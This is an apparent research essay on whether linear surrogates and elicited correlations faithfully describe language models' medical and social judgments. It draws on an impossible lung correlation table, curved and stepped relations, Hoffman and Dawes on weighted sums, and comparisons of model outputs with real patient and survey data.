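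Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without specifying the processes that operate on it. He showed that, with suitable processes, wide classes of representations predict the same behavior. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusion, and listed among the argument's fallacies the idea that behavioral data cannot distinguish the alternatives. Anderson's warning applies to the questions behind the triplet method's main estimates. Hayes-Roth's objection also has force, because rules A and B no longer give the same results once the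 questions change.

### Questions that could tell the rules apart

The Freiburg researchers may already have the data they need. In one check, they moved the midpoint between Patients 1 and 2 away from zero. If the midpoint is +1, the slope ratio is 0.7 and Patient 3's DLCO is 0, how high must Patient 3's FEV1 be before the answer flips to Patient 2?

Under rule A, the stored correlation is 0.7, and the model fills in DLCO values of 0.35 and 1.05 for Patients 1 and 2. Patient 3 is equally far from both when $(f-0.5)^2 + 0.35^2 = (f-1.5)^2 + 1.05^2$, which happens at $f = 1.49$. Under rule B, the prediction from DLCO is 0, so the weighted average is $w_1 f$ and reaches the midpoint at $f = 1/w_1$. That is 1.76 for $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and 1.73 for 0.25. The information is in the constant $\beta_0$ of the logistic regression, which the estimator does not use. (These figures assume that the model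 puts the average DLCO at zero, as the prompt states, and has no general lean toward one patient. Questions with the midpoint at zero would expose such a lean.)

The existing slope ratios might also help distinguish rule A from rule B. Under rule A, the original and swapped ratios should be equal for every pair, while under rule B they differ if one test is noisier than the other. A clear difference would count against rule A, but the published table combines the two ratios into one number.

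New questions could include how noisy a measurement is. A model told that Patient 3's FEV1 came from an unreliable test should give more weight to DLCO if it follows rule B. If the stored correlation is 0.7, doubling the stated error variance from 0.25 to 0.5 should raise the slope ratio from 0.23 to 0.35. Under rule A, the ratio shouldn't change, because that rule ignores measurement error.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, ran experiments of this kind on simpler quantities. They asked nine models to estimate, for example, the ratio of two line lengths or the distance across a maze, from text, an image or both. Then they blurred the images or told the models that the data were noisy. As evidence for a strategy, they checked whether the fitted weights moved in the right direction when conditions changed, rather than relying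 on a good fit under fixed conditions. The patient study did not include this test.

The results give no reason to assume any particular rule. Many models relied less on blurred images when comparing lines, as rule B would suggest. GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect at the maze task from text alone but still gave the image too much weight when it had both. Llama-4 Maverick combined text and images more accurately than a reliability-weighted average would, and a non-linear formula described its answers better than a weighted sum. The experiments did not include gpt-oss-120b, and combining an image with text only loosely resembles comparing patients.

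### Whether the lung correlations fit one population

The estimates for total lung capacity conflict with others in the published table. One can measure how far the conflict extends across all 36 lung correlations without knowing the decision rule.

Take a patient's FEV1/FVC, add total lung capacity and subtract DLCO, all in standard deviations. The variance of this score across any group depends only on the three correlations. With the published estimates of −0.55 (FEV1/FVC and lung capacity), 0.67 (FEV1/FVC and DLCO) and 0.75 (lung capacity and DLCO), it is

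$$3 + 2(-0.55 - 0.67 - 0.75) = -0.94$$

A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Therefore, no group of patients could have these three correlations. Mathematicians call a table of correlations positive semi-definite if no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance, and every true correlation table has this property. Beer, Gong and colleagues (2017) give a similar short proof in *How Accurate Are Expert Estimations of Correlation?*

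For three variables with correlations $a$, $b$ and $c$, there is a convenient equivalent. The determinant, $1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$, must not be negative. Four of the 84 possible sets of three lung variables fail:

| Conflicting pair | Correlations with a third variable | Lowest possible value | Estimate | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEV1/FVC and lung capacity | DLCO: 0.67 and 0.75 | 0.01 | −0.55 | −0.87 |
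| FEV1/FVC and lung capacity | FEV1: 0.69 and 0.55 | −0.23 | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| FEV1/FVC and lung capacity | FEF25-75: 0.73 and 0.42 | −0.31 | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| KCO (DLCO per unit of lung volume) and lung capacity | DLCO: 0.68 and 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

Every failure involves total lung capacity. Without it, the complete table for the other eight lung variables passes the test. The multiple sclerosis table also passes, but this is less impressive because its correlations are small, and small correlations rarely conflict.

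Because of this conflict, a standard regression that predicts lung capacity from DLCO and FEV1/FVC using the lung table's correlations would explain an impossible 257% of the variance.

Human experts have the same trouble when they estimate correlations one pair at a time. *Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to a statistical tool for expert judgments, warns that pairwise answers about more than two variables may not form a valid table. *Setoka* (2026) replaces an invalid table with the nearest valid one. *Rehabilitation of improper correlation matrices* (Frigessi, Løland and colleagues, 2009) describes a repair that takes into account how much the expert trusts each entry. A repaired table is usable, but the repair doesn't show which estimate was wrong or why.

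### What could have caused the conflict

Chance probably doesn't explain why the estimated correlations conflict. Beer and colleagues judge experts' accuracy by how far their estimates must move to become consistent. By that measure, all three correlations in the worst case would have to be wrong by about 0.16, each in the direction that makes the conflict worse. Even if repeated answers to the same question added no information, the published confidence intervals should widen only by a factor of 1.7 with three answers per question, or 2.4 with six.

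A distortion in the estimator is more plausible, provided that it inflates correlations. Uniform shrinkage can't explain the conflict, because multiplying every entry of a valid table by the same number between 0 and 1 always gives another valid table. Rule B as published can shrink some pairs more than others, but the stored correlations would then have the same signs as the estimates and be further from zero, so they would conflict even more. Rule A would reproduce the stored correlations exactly, including any conflict, and rule C would give zeros. So none of the three rules, applied to one consistent set of stored correlations, could have produced the lung table except by chance.

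If every estimate were too high by the same factor, making the table valid would require cutting all of them by about 35%. FEV1 and DLCO would then correlate at 0.47 instead of 0.72, closer to the figures for real patients. The prompt's reminder about high correlations could inflate the estimates, and so could the corrected version of rule B if the model assumed very noisy tests. A smaller overall distortion would be enough to make the table invalid if it mostly affected the correlations involving lung capacity.

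The remaining explanation is that the model's answers about different pairs of variables don't reflect a single patient population. Perhaps they reflect restrictive disease for one pair and obstructive disease for the next. Answers that all reflected one clinic with both kinds of patients would not conflict, because correlations within a single population are consistent with each other.

Language models may lack a joint picture of related questions when they answer them separately. Nobody appears to have tested this for correlations, but a growing literature examines probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, combined models' answers about related events into sums that should equal zero. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the result for GPT-4, whose sums deviated systematically from zero in a way that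 resembled human errors.

The closest parallel to the patient study is an experiment in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). The researchers asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film getting at least 95% on a review site, and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules of probability. For instance, the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and an event cannot be less likely than a narrower one it includes. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

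Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that lasts across chats. The patient study resembles the separate chats, since the model compares one pair of variables at a time and never sees the other correlations. The good results within a single chat don't show that the model has a common representation there either, because a model that can see its previous answers may just choose the next one to fit them. The violation rates also don't measure how large the violations were.

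Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the conflicts between a model's answers to separate questions and found that they need not be large. Each of seven recent models read some records, for example the past accuracy of several news sources. In separate calls, it then gave the probability of an event, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the event in two cases, if the source was careful and if it was careless. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each case. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, it was off by less than two percentage points on average.

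But Potash's prompts contained all the relevant evidence. When they also gave every number for a simple problem, every model was nearly exact. When they gave only verbal descriptions and the question linked several claims, the mismatch for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 grew to the equivalent of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points near a probability of 50%. The lung questions are arguably harder, because the model has to supply the relationships from memory. The seven models Potash tested also did not include gpt-oss-120b.

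Potash asked some questions in three different wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions, and rewording the lung capacity questions would show which kind of conflict the table contains. In his test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, and changes of wording moved it about equally in both. But GLM's mismatches mostly scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's varied around other values, so averaging repeated answers would not remove Gemini's. Potash also found that answers with larger mismatches tended to be less accurate, partly because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. This is still a reason to trust the correlations with lung capacity less than the others.

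The amount of inconsistency depends on the check and on how one reads the answer. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, yet it failed 29% of the tests of whether its probabilities stayed in the right order as a quantity changed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 0.293 when read from the model's scores for the first token of its answer and 0.122 when the model wrote out a number. Perfect consistency is also too strict a standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found it in at most 0.206% of cases, but its test made almost no allowance for rounding. The inconsistency in the lung table is far larger than rounding could explain.

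Even a lasting contradiction in the answers would not prove that the network's internal information is contradictory. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, extracted probabilities from the internal representations of open models, and these were more consistent than those the models reported. The extraction method enforced rules of probability, which accounts for some of the improvement. But the extracted probabilities were also close to the true ones, which enforcing consistency alone could not have guaranteed.

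The individual estimates could still be right even though they conflict. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully fit together. The model might really use a correlation of 0.72 whenever it compares FEV1 with DLCO, and a conflicting one when lung capacity comes up. Researchers could check whether it switches between diseases by repeating the questions about lung capacity after telling the model that every patient has COPD and none has restrictive disease. If the conflict disappeared, switching would be the likely cause. If it remained, the reminder in the prompt and the formula that turns slopes into correlations would be more likely causes.

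## What a linear surrogate can miss

The calculations so far assume that a model relates FEV1 to DLCO along a straight line, so that a single number can describe the relation. If the relation bends, jumps or differs between groups of patients, a linear surrogate still produces a slope, and readers can't tell from the slope alone that a single straight line is a poor description.

### A curve, a hidden group and a step

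A researcher might give a model various values of one medical measurement, $x$, ask it to estimate another, $y$, and fit a line to the answers. Both measurements are in standard deviations from the average.

Suppose the model's estimate of $y$ is always $x^2 - 1$. The estimate is −1 for an average patient and 3 for a patient two standard deviations from the average in either direction. Although $x$ fully determines the estimate, the slope of the fitted line and the correlation are both 0 if the values of $x$ are symmetric around the average, because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. Real relations can also be U-shaped. In the International Stroke Trial, systolic blood pressure has a U-shaped association with patients' outcomes, as Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*.

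The second case involves two equally common diseases, whose patients have the same averages and spreads. Among patients with one disease, $x$ and $y$ correlate at +0.6, and among patients with the other they correlate at −0.6. A model given the disease should estimate $y$ as $0.6x$ or $-0.6x$. A model not given the disease should average the two, which gives 0 whatever $x$ is. This is correct for the mixed population, but it hides that $x$ helps predict $y$ within each disease.

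In the third case, the model's estimate is −0.8 for any $x$ below average and +0.8 for any $x$ above it. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = 0.8 \times \frac{\sum |x|}{\sum x^2}$$

On a grid from −1.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, the two sums are both 11.2, so the slope is 0.80. On a grid from −2.8 to 2.8 with the same steps, the sums are 42 and 81.2, and the slope is 0.41, even though only the questions have changed. This change can't be detected from the quality of the fit, because the line explains 80% of the variance on the narrow grid and 78% on the wide one.

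A plot of the estimates against $x$ would show the curve and the step. If the model averages over the two diseases, the plot would be flat and would not show them. If the model instead picked one disease each time it answered, repeated answers would fall along two crossing lines, which would be visible in a plot of the individual answers but not in a plot of their averages. The reliable way to separate the two diseases is to name the disease in the question.

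### Straight boundaries from curved relations

Triplet answers are harder to check by eye. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fixed FEV1 values of Patients 1 and 2, and let $g(x)$ be the model's best guess at the DLCO of a patient whose FEV1 is $x$. Under rule A (fill in, ordinary distance), the slope ratio is

$$\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1} = \frac{g(b) - g(a)}{b - a}$$

The rule uses the curve $g$ only at two points, so the boundary between the two answers is straight however strongly $g$ bends. If the model follows this rule, the straight boundaries that Kabus and colleagues found are not evidence against $g$ being U-shaped or a step.

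The slope ratio depends on the FEV1 values of Patients 1 and 2. With the step, the ratio is 1.6 if their values are −0.5 and 0.5, 0.8 if they are −1 and 1, and 0 if both are on the same side of the average. With the U-shape, the ratio is 0 if the midpoint between the two patients' values is at the average, 2 if it is at +1, and −2 if it is at −1.

Moving the midpoint is therefore a better test of linearity than the regression's fit. When Kabus and colleagues moved it, their estimates stayed steady near the average, which is evidence against a sharp step there. The estimates shrank at midpoints further from the average, which could mean that the relation flattens at both ends.

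Even this test can miss a U-shaped relationship, because the estimator multiplies the original slope ratio by the swapped one. A patient with a high $y$ is as likely to have a very low $x$ as a very high one, so the best guess at $x$ is always the average. The swapped ratio is therefore 0, which makes the product 0 at every midpoint. Looking at the two ratios separately would reveal the curve.

If the model picked a disease anew for each answer, the hidden groups would be detectable in its answers. For example, when Patient 3's FEV1 is 0.3, both diseases point to Patient 2 as long as Patient 3's DLCO is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, the two diseases point to different patients, so the share of answers for Patient 2 would fall to about half on both sides. Kabus and colleagues report shares that changed in only one direction. This is evidence against the model switching diseases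 within a pair of variables, though it could still use different diseases for different pairs.

### Why weighted sums fit so many judgments

Decades before language models existed, researchers were fitting weighted sums to clinicians' judgments and debating what a good fit means. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) borrowed the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so testing their composition can't distinguish them, but optical tests show that their crystals have different structures. Hoffman called a formula that predicts someone's judgments "paramorphic" because it may match the judgments without matching the process that produces them.

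He gave the example of a judge whose ratings equal $X + Y$, where the sum is never negative. The ratings then also equal $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$. The second formula looks like a much more complicated way of thinking, but no set of ratings could show which formula the judge used.

In Hoffman's data, weighted sums matched judges' ratings closely, even for a judge who described a more complicated method. Two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information about each, and weighted sums of that information correlated with their ratings at 0.948 and 0.829. Another judge, a counseling psychologist, rated sociability from eight personality scores. He described a method in which some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman reports that a formula built from this description, with products and curves, correlated with the psychologist's ratings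 at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That is possible, but the comparison of fits is poor evidence for it. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed ratings of neuroticism from two test scores, one with eight levels and the other with three. The ratings follow a multiplicative rule exactly, without any noise:

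$$Y = 30 + (X_1 - 6)(4 - X_2)$$

A weighted sum correlates with these ratings at 0.930, even though the true formula is multiplicative. The standard way of fitting a multiplicative formula at the time reached only 0.899 because it assumed the wrong zero points for the scales. The weighted sum also badly misrepresents the effect of the second score. It adds 1.5 points per level for everyone, while the true effect ranges from +5 points for people with the lowest first score to −2 for people with the highest. Birnbaum's remedy was to plot a separate curve for each level of the second score. An additive rule would produce parallel curves, but these cross.

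Weighted sums fit so well because of how people choose and code the inputs. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, writes that weighted sums have been extremely successful at representing judges where the inputs are "conditionally monotone", meaning that a higher value of each input goes with a higher judgment, whatever the values of the others. He cites *Linear models in decision making*, a 1974 review he wrote with Bernard Corrigan. The true relations only need to be close enough to linear over the range in question.

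A calculation shows how much this condition matters. Suppose a judge multiplies two scores, each from 1 to 5. Raising either score always raises the product, and a weighted sum explains 90% of the variance in the judge's answers, even though the judge multiplies the scores rather than adding them. If the scores instead run from −2 to 2, raising one raises the product when the other is positive and lowers it when the other is negative, and a weighted sum explains none of the variance.

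Most medical variables are conditionally monotone, or doctors record them so that they are. We should therefore expect a linear formula to fit a model's medical answers well under a wide range of internal processes. Non-linear patterns can still go unnoticed for a long time. Birnbaum mentions an earlier comparison in which a linear formula beat a multiplicative one for all 29 clinicians who judged patients from their scores on the MMPI, a personality test. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed a much-used set of clinicians' MMPI judgments and reports that formulas that included the scatter in a patient's scores fitted better than the linear one, with systematic patterns that made psychological sense.

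### Heart disease risk in 20,000 invented patients

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used a linear surrogate on a much larger scale than the triplet study. They invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors for heart disease and stroke, drawing each factor independently of the others. They asked three models that are now old (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for each patient's ten-year risk as a percentage, ten times per patient, and fitted a linear regression to the answers.

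The regressions explained 68% to 88% of the variation in the answers. Most risk factors had the same sign in all three models, but the weights for the waist-hip ratio were 0.43 for GPT-4, 3.95 for Claude and −0.31 for Gemini. A high ratio is an established risk factor, so Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have encoded incorrect or inconsistent knowledge.

The differences look smaller in practical units. The weights give the change in risk when the ratio rises by 1.0, but most people's ratios lie between about 0.8 and 1. A rise of 0.1 changes the predicted risk by 0.04, 0.39 and −0.03 percentage points, whereas diabetes adds 14.6 points in GPT-4. It would be fairer to say that none of the models' risk estimates depended much on the waist-hip ratio when the models were also given 19 other factors.

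The confidence intervals, like those in the triplet study, are calculated as if repeated answers were independent. If ten answers about one patient carried little more information than a single answer, the intervals would be about three times as wide. The interval for GPT-4's waist-hip weight would then include 0, but Claude's waist-hip weight would still be clearly positive.

The regression weights fitted to GPT-4's answers also depended on which other risk factors the prompt included. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer factors, the waist-hip weight ranged from 0.13 to 1.84. Current smoking added 5.4 points with the full list and 9.0 with the shortest. Because the factors were independent, dropping some from the regression should not systematically change the weights of the others, so GPT-4's answers must have changed. Perhaps GPT-4 inferred some of the missing information,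 for instance that a smoker is more likely to have other problems. If so, each weight combines the factor's own influence with that of whatever the model associates with it, in proportions that depend on what the prompt leaves out.

The regression can also predict impossible risks. For a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has ordinary blood pressure, weight and blood tests, the published regression weights for GPT-4 give a ten-year risk of about −12%. Risk can't go below 0, so a model's answers have to level off for healthy people if they are to be sensible, and a straight line can't level off. A regression can therefore explain more than 80% of the variation in a model's answers and still be badly wrong about people like her.

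Han and colleagues conclude that linear regression sufficiently explained the models' knowledge. They support this with a test on 357,113 participants in the UK Biobank, a health study, in which the GPT-4 surrogate ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard American risk calculator (0.736 against 0.726, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They argue that a surrogate's weights are worth interpreting only if it predicts well.

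But a linear model can predict well even if its weights are wrong. Dawes describes an attempt to predict professors' ratings of 111 graduate students from the students' test scores, grades and college selectivity. Predictions from fitted weights correlated with the ratings at 0.38 in new data, while weighting all three inputs equally gave a correlation of 0.48. If quite different weights can predict equally well or better, we cannot infer from good predictions which weights GPT-4 uses, if it uses any.

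In the same study's kidney and lung experiments, the models' direct answers clustered around particular values, while the surrogates gave smooth distributions. Han and colleagues count the smoothing as an advantage, and it may be one for a doctor who wants a stable prediction. But smoothing also removes jumps like the one in the step example, so the surrogate misses that part of the model's behavior.

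### Fitting a line to a model's own reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) fit a separate linear surrogate around each input instead of one for all inputs. (LAMP stands for Local Attribution Mapping Probe, but the method does not read hidden states.) For example, they ask a model how likely a film review is to be positive, and have it list its reasons with an importance weight for each. They condense the reasons to five, change the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same review and ask for a new probability. They do this fifty times, then fit a linear regression from the weights to the probability.

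The regressions explained only 16% to 42% of the variation on average, across four models and three kinds of text. One reason is that changing the weights moves a model's probability most in the middle of the range and almost not at all near 0 or 1, where there is little besides noise to explain. For film reviews, the regressions explained 59% of the variation for GPT-4.1-mini when its probabilities were between 0.2 and 0.8, and 39% when they were nearer 0 or 1. A slope measured on an ambiguous review would greatly overstate how strongly the model responds to an obvious one.

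Chen and colleagues also worked out how far to change the weights. Their approximation for the error of the fitted line is

$$\text{error}(\delta) \approx \frac{1}{36}\lVert H\rVert^2\,\delta^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^{d}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the largest change, $H$ measures how curved the true relation is, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answers, $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of reasons. With five reasons, doubling $\delta$ multiplies the error from curvature by 16 and divides the error from noise by 32. An intermediate range is therefore best, and it shrinks as the relation becomes more curved. When the researchers discarded answers outside the estimated best range, the share of variation explained rose in every case, by up to 16 percentage points. Kabus and colleagues used a single grid for all their variables and made no such adjustment.

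A model that receives new importance weights may adjust its answer just to fit them. To check this, Chen and colleagues had the texts themselves rewritten to shift the emphasis, for example by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging" in one review. They asked the model for a probability and new weights, put the weights into the surrogate and compared its probability with the model's. The mean squared errors ranged from 0.004 to 0.076, so the surrogates were typically off by 7 to 28 percentage points. This was much better than always guessing 50%. However, they do not seem to have tested the model's probability for the original text as a guess, which might also have been close because the rewriting preserved most of the meaning.

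A formal test rejected linearity for only 63 of the 529 surrogates. But each surrogate had only about 50 noisy answers, so the test would often fail to detect a moderate curve. Chen and colleagues say that the linear model shows which stated reasons the answers respond to, and that nobody should use it to explain the underlying mechanism.

The LAMP paper also compares LAMP with a method that uses the network's internal gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. On two open models, LAMP's surrogates fitted better, explaining 41% and 37% of the variation, against 26% and 22% for the gradient method. On new inputs, the gradient method did better, with squared errors of 0.006 and 0.022, against 0.037 and 0.106 for LAMP. The errors varied so much that neither difference was statistically significant, but the result is another reminder that a surrogate with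 a better fit may not describe the model better.

### Finding flaws that researchers planted

None of these studies could compare a surrogate with the rule its language model follows, because nobody knows that rule. Liu and Yang avoided this problem by auditing models whose behavior they controlled. They trained eight clinical models, two each of four kinds ranging from logistic regressions to small neural networks, on patients from the International Stroke Trial. The models used 25 facts about each patient to predict either death alone or a combined outcome of death or dependency. The researchers also made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could send invented patients to a model but see only the model's predictions.

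The flaws resemble problems that a plain linear surrogate would miss or blur. Liu and Yang measured them in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7.

| Planted flaw | Example | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden step | The risk of death jumps when systolic pressure exceeds 159 | 24 of 24 |
| A subgroup with too low a risk | The predicted risk of death is too low for women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
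| A reversed risk factor | Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowers the predicted risk of death | 21 of 24 |

All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression for death in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This was the smallest effect they reversed. It was originally 0.29 on average, while the others were between 0.44 and 1.75.

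So queries can find steps and interactions, but this auditor used more than a weighted sum. It chose its own questions, and its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, including bends and products of two variables. Its prompt listed the three kinds of flaw to look for, and most of the flaws were large. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds found all 24 flaws. How well the auditor or the script would find kinds of flaw not named in advance is unknown.

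The auditor's surrogates explained 97.6% of the variance in the models' predictions on average, compared with 95.9% for a simpler 42-term formula. They did worst on the neural networks, explaining only 92.3% for one of them. Even with this much variance explained, the typical error for neural networks was 0.27 in log-odds, which is enough to put the odds off by about 30% and nearly as large as the one effect whose reversal the auditor missed. Language models are far larger networks that take open-ended text instead of 25 numbers, so there is little reason to expect a weighted sum of two variables to do better on them.

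A program could test 1,089 of the auditor's problem reports on the audited model, and 60% of them failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, typically a minor step in a model built from decision trees. In 15% of the 1,089 reports, the program could not find the described problem in the model.

Liu and Yang also ran audits of the two unaltered neural networks in which GPT-6 Astra could read the weights. The surrogates explained 95.1% of the variance with this access and 94.7% with queries alone. Access to the weights added little because the task was to reproduce the networks' predictions, which anyone can sample freely by querying them.

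Even a faithful surrogate could contain relationships that did not hold among patients. The auditor listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that were not established medical knowledge, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Much of what the auditor found was noise the models had learned from their training data.

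## Comparisons with data about real populations

A formula that accurately describes a model's answers can still be wrong about a real population. The correlations it implies can match the population's in sign or rank order without matching in size. The rank order is right when the pairs most closely linked in the population data are also the most closely linked in the answers. Size is harder to match. If all of a model's correlations were twice the population values, their signs and rank order would be right, but they would still mislead anyone who used the numbers.

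### The lung correlations beside real patients

Chuang and Lin measured five of the nine lung variables that Kabus and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b about, so ten of the model's correlations can be compared with correlations in real patients. One of the five is RV/TLC, the share of total lung capacity (TLC) that stays in the lungs after a full breath out. It rises when a disease traps air.

| Pair | gpt-oss-120b | Men with COPD |
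|---|---|---|
| FEV1 and FEV1/FVC | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| TLC and RV/TLC | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| FEV1/FVC and RV/TLC | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| FEV1/FVC and TLC | −0.55 | −0.32 |
| DLCO and RV/TLC | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| FEV1/FVC and DLCO | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| FEV1 and DLCO | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| FEV1 and RV/TLC | −0.21 | −0.67 |
| FEV1 and TLC | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| DLCO and TLC | 0.75 | −0.28 |

Eight of the ten signs match. Both mismatches involve total lung capacity, and one of them is the strongest correlation in the model's whole lung table, the 0.75 between DLCO and TLC. Kabus and colleagues call this value consistent with the known relation between gas transfer and structural lung damage, though they note that the relation can vary with the type of disease. Among the Taiwanese men, larger lungs went with poorer gas transfer. Changing the model's 0.75 to −0.75 would also remove the worst contradiction in its table, because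 DLCO, TLC and FEV1/FVC could then come from a single population. (The other mismatch is less clear, since −0.11 is too close to zero to be statistically significant.)

The model's correlations rank the pairs fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 between the two columns, but their sizes are inaccurate. They differ from the patients' correlations by 0.38 on average, while guessing 0 for every pair would give an average error of only 0.36. Much of the model's error comes from the pair DLCO and TLC. Without that pair, the average error is 0.31 for the model and 0.37 for the zero guess. The model exaggerates some correlations but badly understates the one between FEV1 and RV/TLC.

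Chance can't account for the largest gaps. With 88 men, a 95% confidence interval around the 0.34 between FEV1 and DLCO runs from about 0.14 to 0.51, well short of 0.72. A difference in population is a better candidate, because all the men had COPD and the main prompts named no patient group. Correlations usually weaken in a group whose members resemble each other. If $r$ is the correlation in a wide population and $u$ is the group's standard deviation of FEV1 divided by the population's, selecting people by their FEV1 gives

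$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

$u$ would have to be about 0.35 to lower the correlation from 0.72 to 0.34. The men's FEV1 had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points of the value predicted for a healthy person. The standard deviation in the wider population would therefore have to be about 55 points, which is larger than in any realistic population. This kind of selection could explain part of the gap but not most of it.

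A different mix of diseases could explain the wrong signs more easily. Gas transfer can be low both in COPD, where the lungs are enlarged, and in restrictive diseases, where they are small. Data from a clinic that treated both could well show a positive correlation between TLC and DLCO, even if the correlation among its COPD patients was negative.

### Opinions about guns and the climate

For political and social opinions, at least one older model reproduced the pattern of correlations better. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of topics. They then told OpenAI's GPT-4o how an imagined person had rated one statement, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and asked it to predict that person's rating of another. They used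 20,160 prompts, one for each ordered pair of statements and each possible rating of the first.

The correlations calculated from GPT-4o's predictions agreed with those among people at *r* = 0.77. A model could produce this agreement by treating similarly worded statements as related, so Ma and Powell repeated the comparison for pairs of statements that a separate embedding model placed far apart, and the agreement fell only to 0.72. For instance, people's desire for the government to prioritize climate change correlated at 0.58 with their belief that more guns are bad for society, although the two statements share little wording.

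Similar wording biased GPT-4o's predictions. The model ranked 65% of pairs too high when the statements were less closely linked among people than their wording would suggest, and 71% too low when they were more closely linked.

The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 in roughly a bell curve, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Ma and Powell conclude that the model overestimates how strongly attitudes are linked, but their method of calculating correlations could produce much of this effect. Each of GPT-4o's correlations comes from five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement, and the predictions have almost no randomness. If the stated answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the predictions are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the prediction rises by only 0.4 per step, but the correlation is 0.89 because the predictions lie close to a straight line. Real people's answers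 scatter around such a line, which lowers their correlation, so comparing slopes would have been fairer.

### Simulated people who are too predictable

The same problem can arise whenever a model plays many people. Suppose that, in a two-party system, party accounts for 20% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated opinions. If the same party's supporters score higher on both, the opinions correlate at 0.2 across voters. Suppose also that a model represents these relationships accurately but gives each invented voter the average answer for their party. Its answers will correlate at 1 because they leave out the differences between people in the same party, even though nothing the model has learned about politics is exaggerated.

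Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, report some very large exaggerations that are probably partly due to this effect. They took three surveys about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and had language models answer as each participant. The models were given profiles that included each participant's demographics, attitudes, media habits and details of the people they discussed things with.

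| Survey | Correlation between believing and sharing, people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Climate change, United States | 0.42 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

The profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 58% to 87% in the simulated answers. But Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before calculating these figures. An average over several models contains less random variation than one person's answer, which raises both kinds of figure. The researchers also instructed the models to answer only from the profile, whereas a real person's answers depend on many things that no profile records.

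Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report results that are harder to explain away, and for much newer models, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey participants. For the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, they drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities for the options, so that the simulated people varied as individuals do. Opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, still correlated 1.6 to 3.2 times as strongly as among real people. For two separate samples of real people, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.08.

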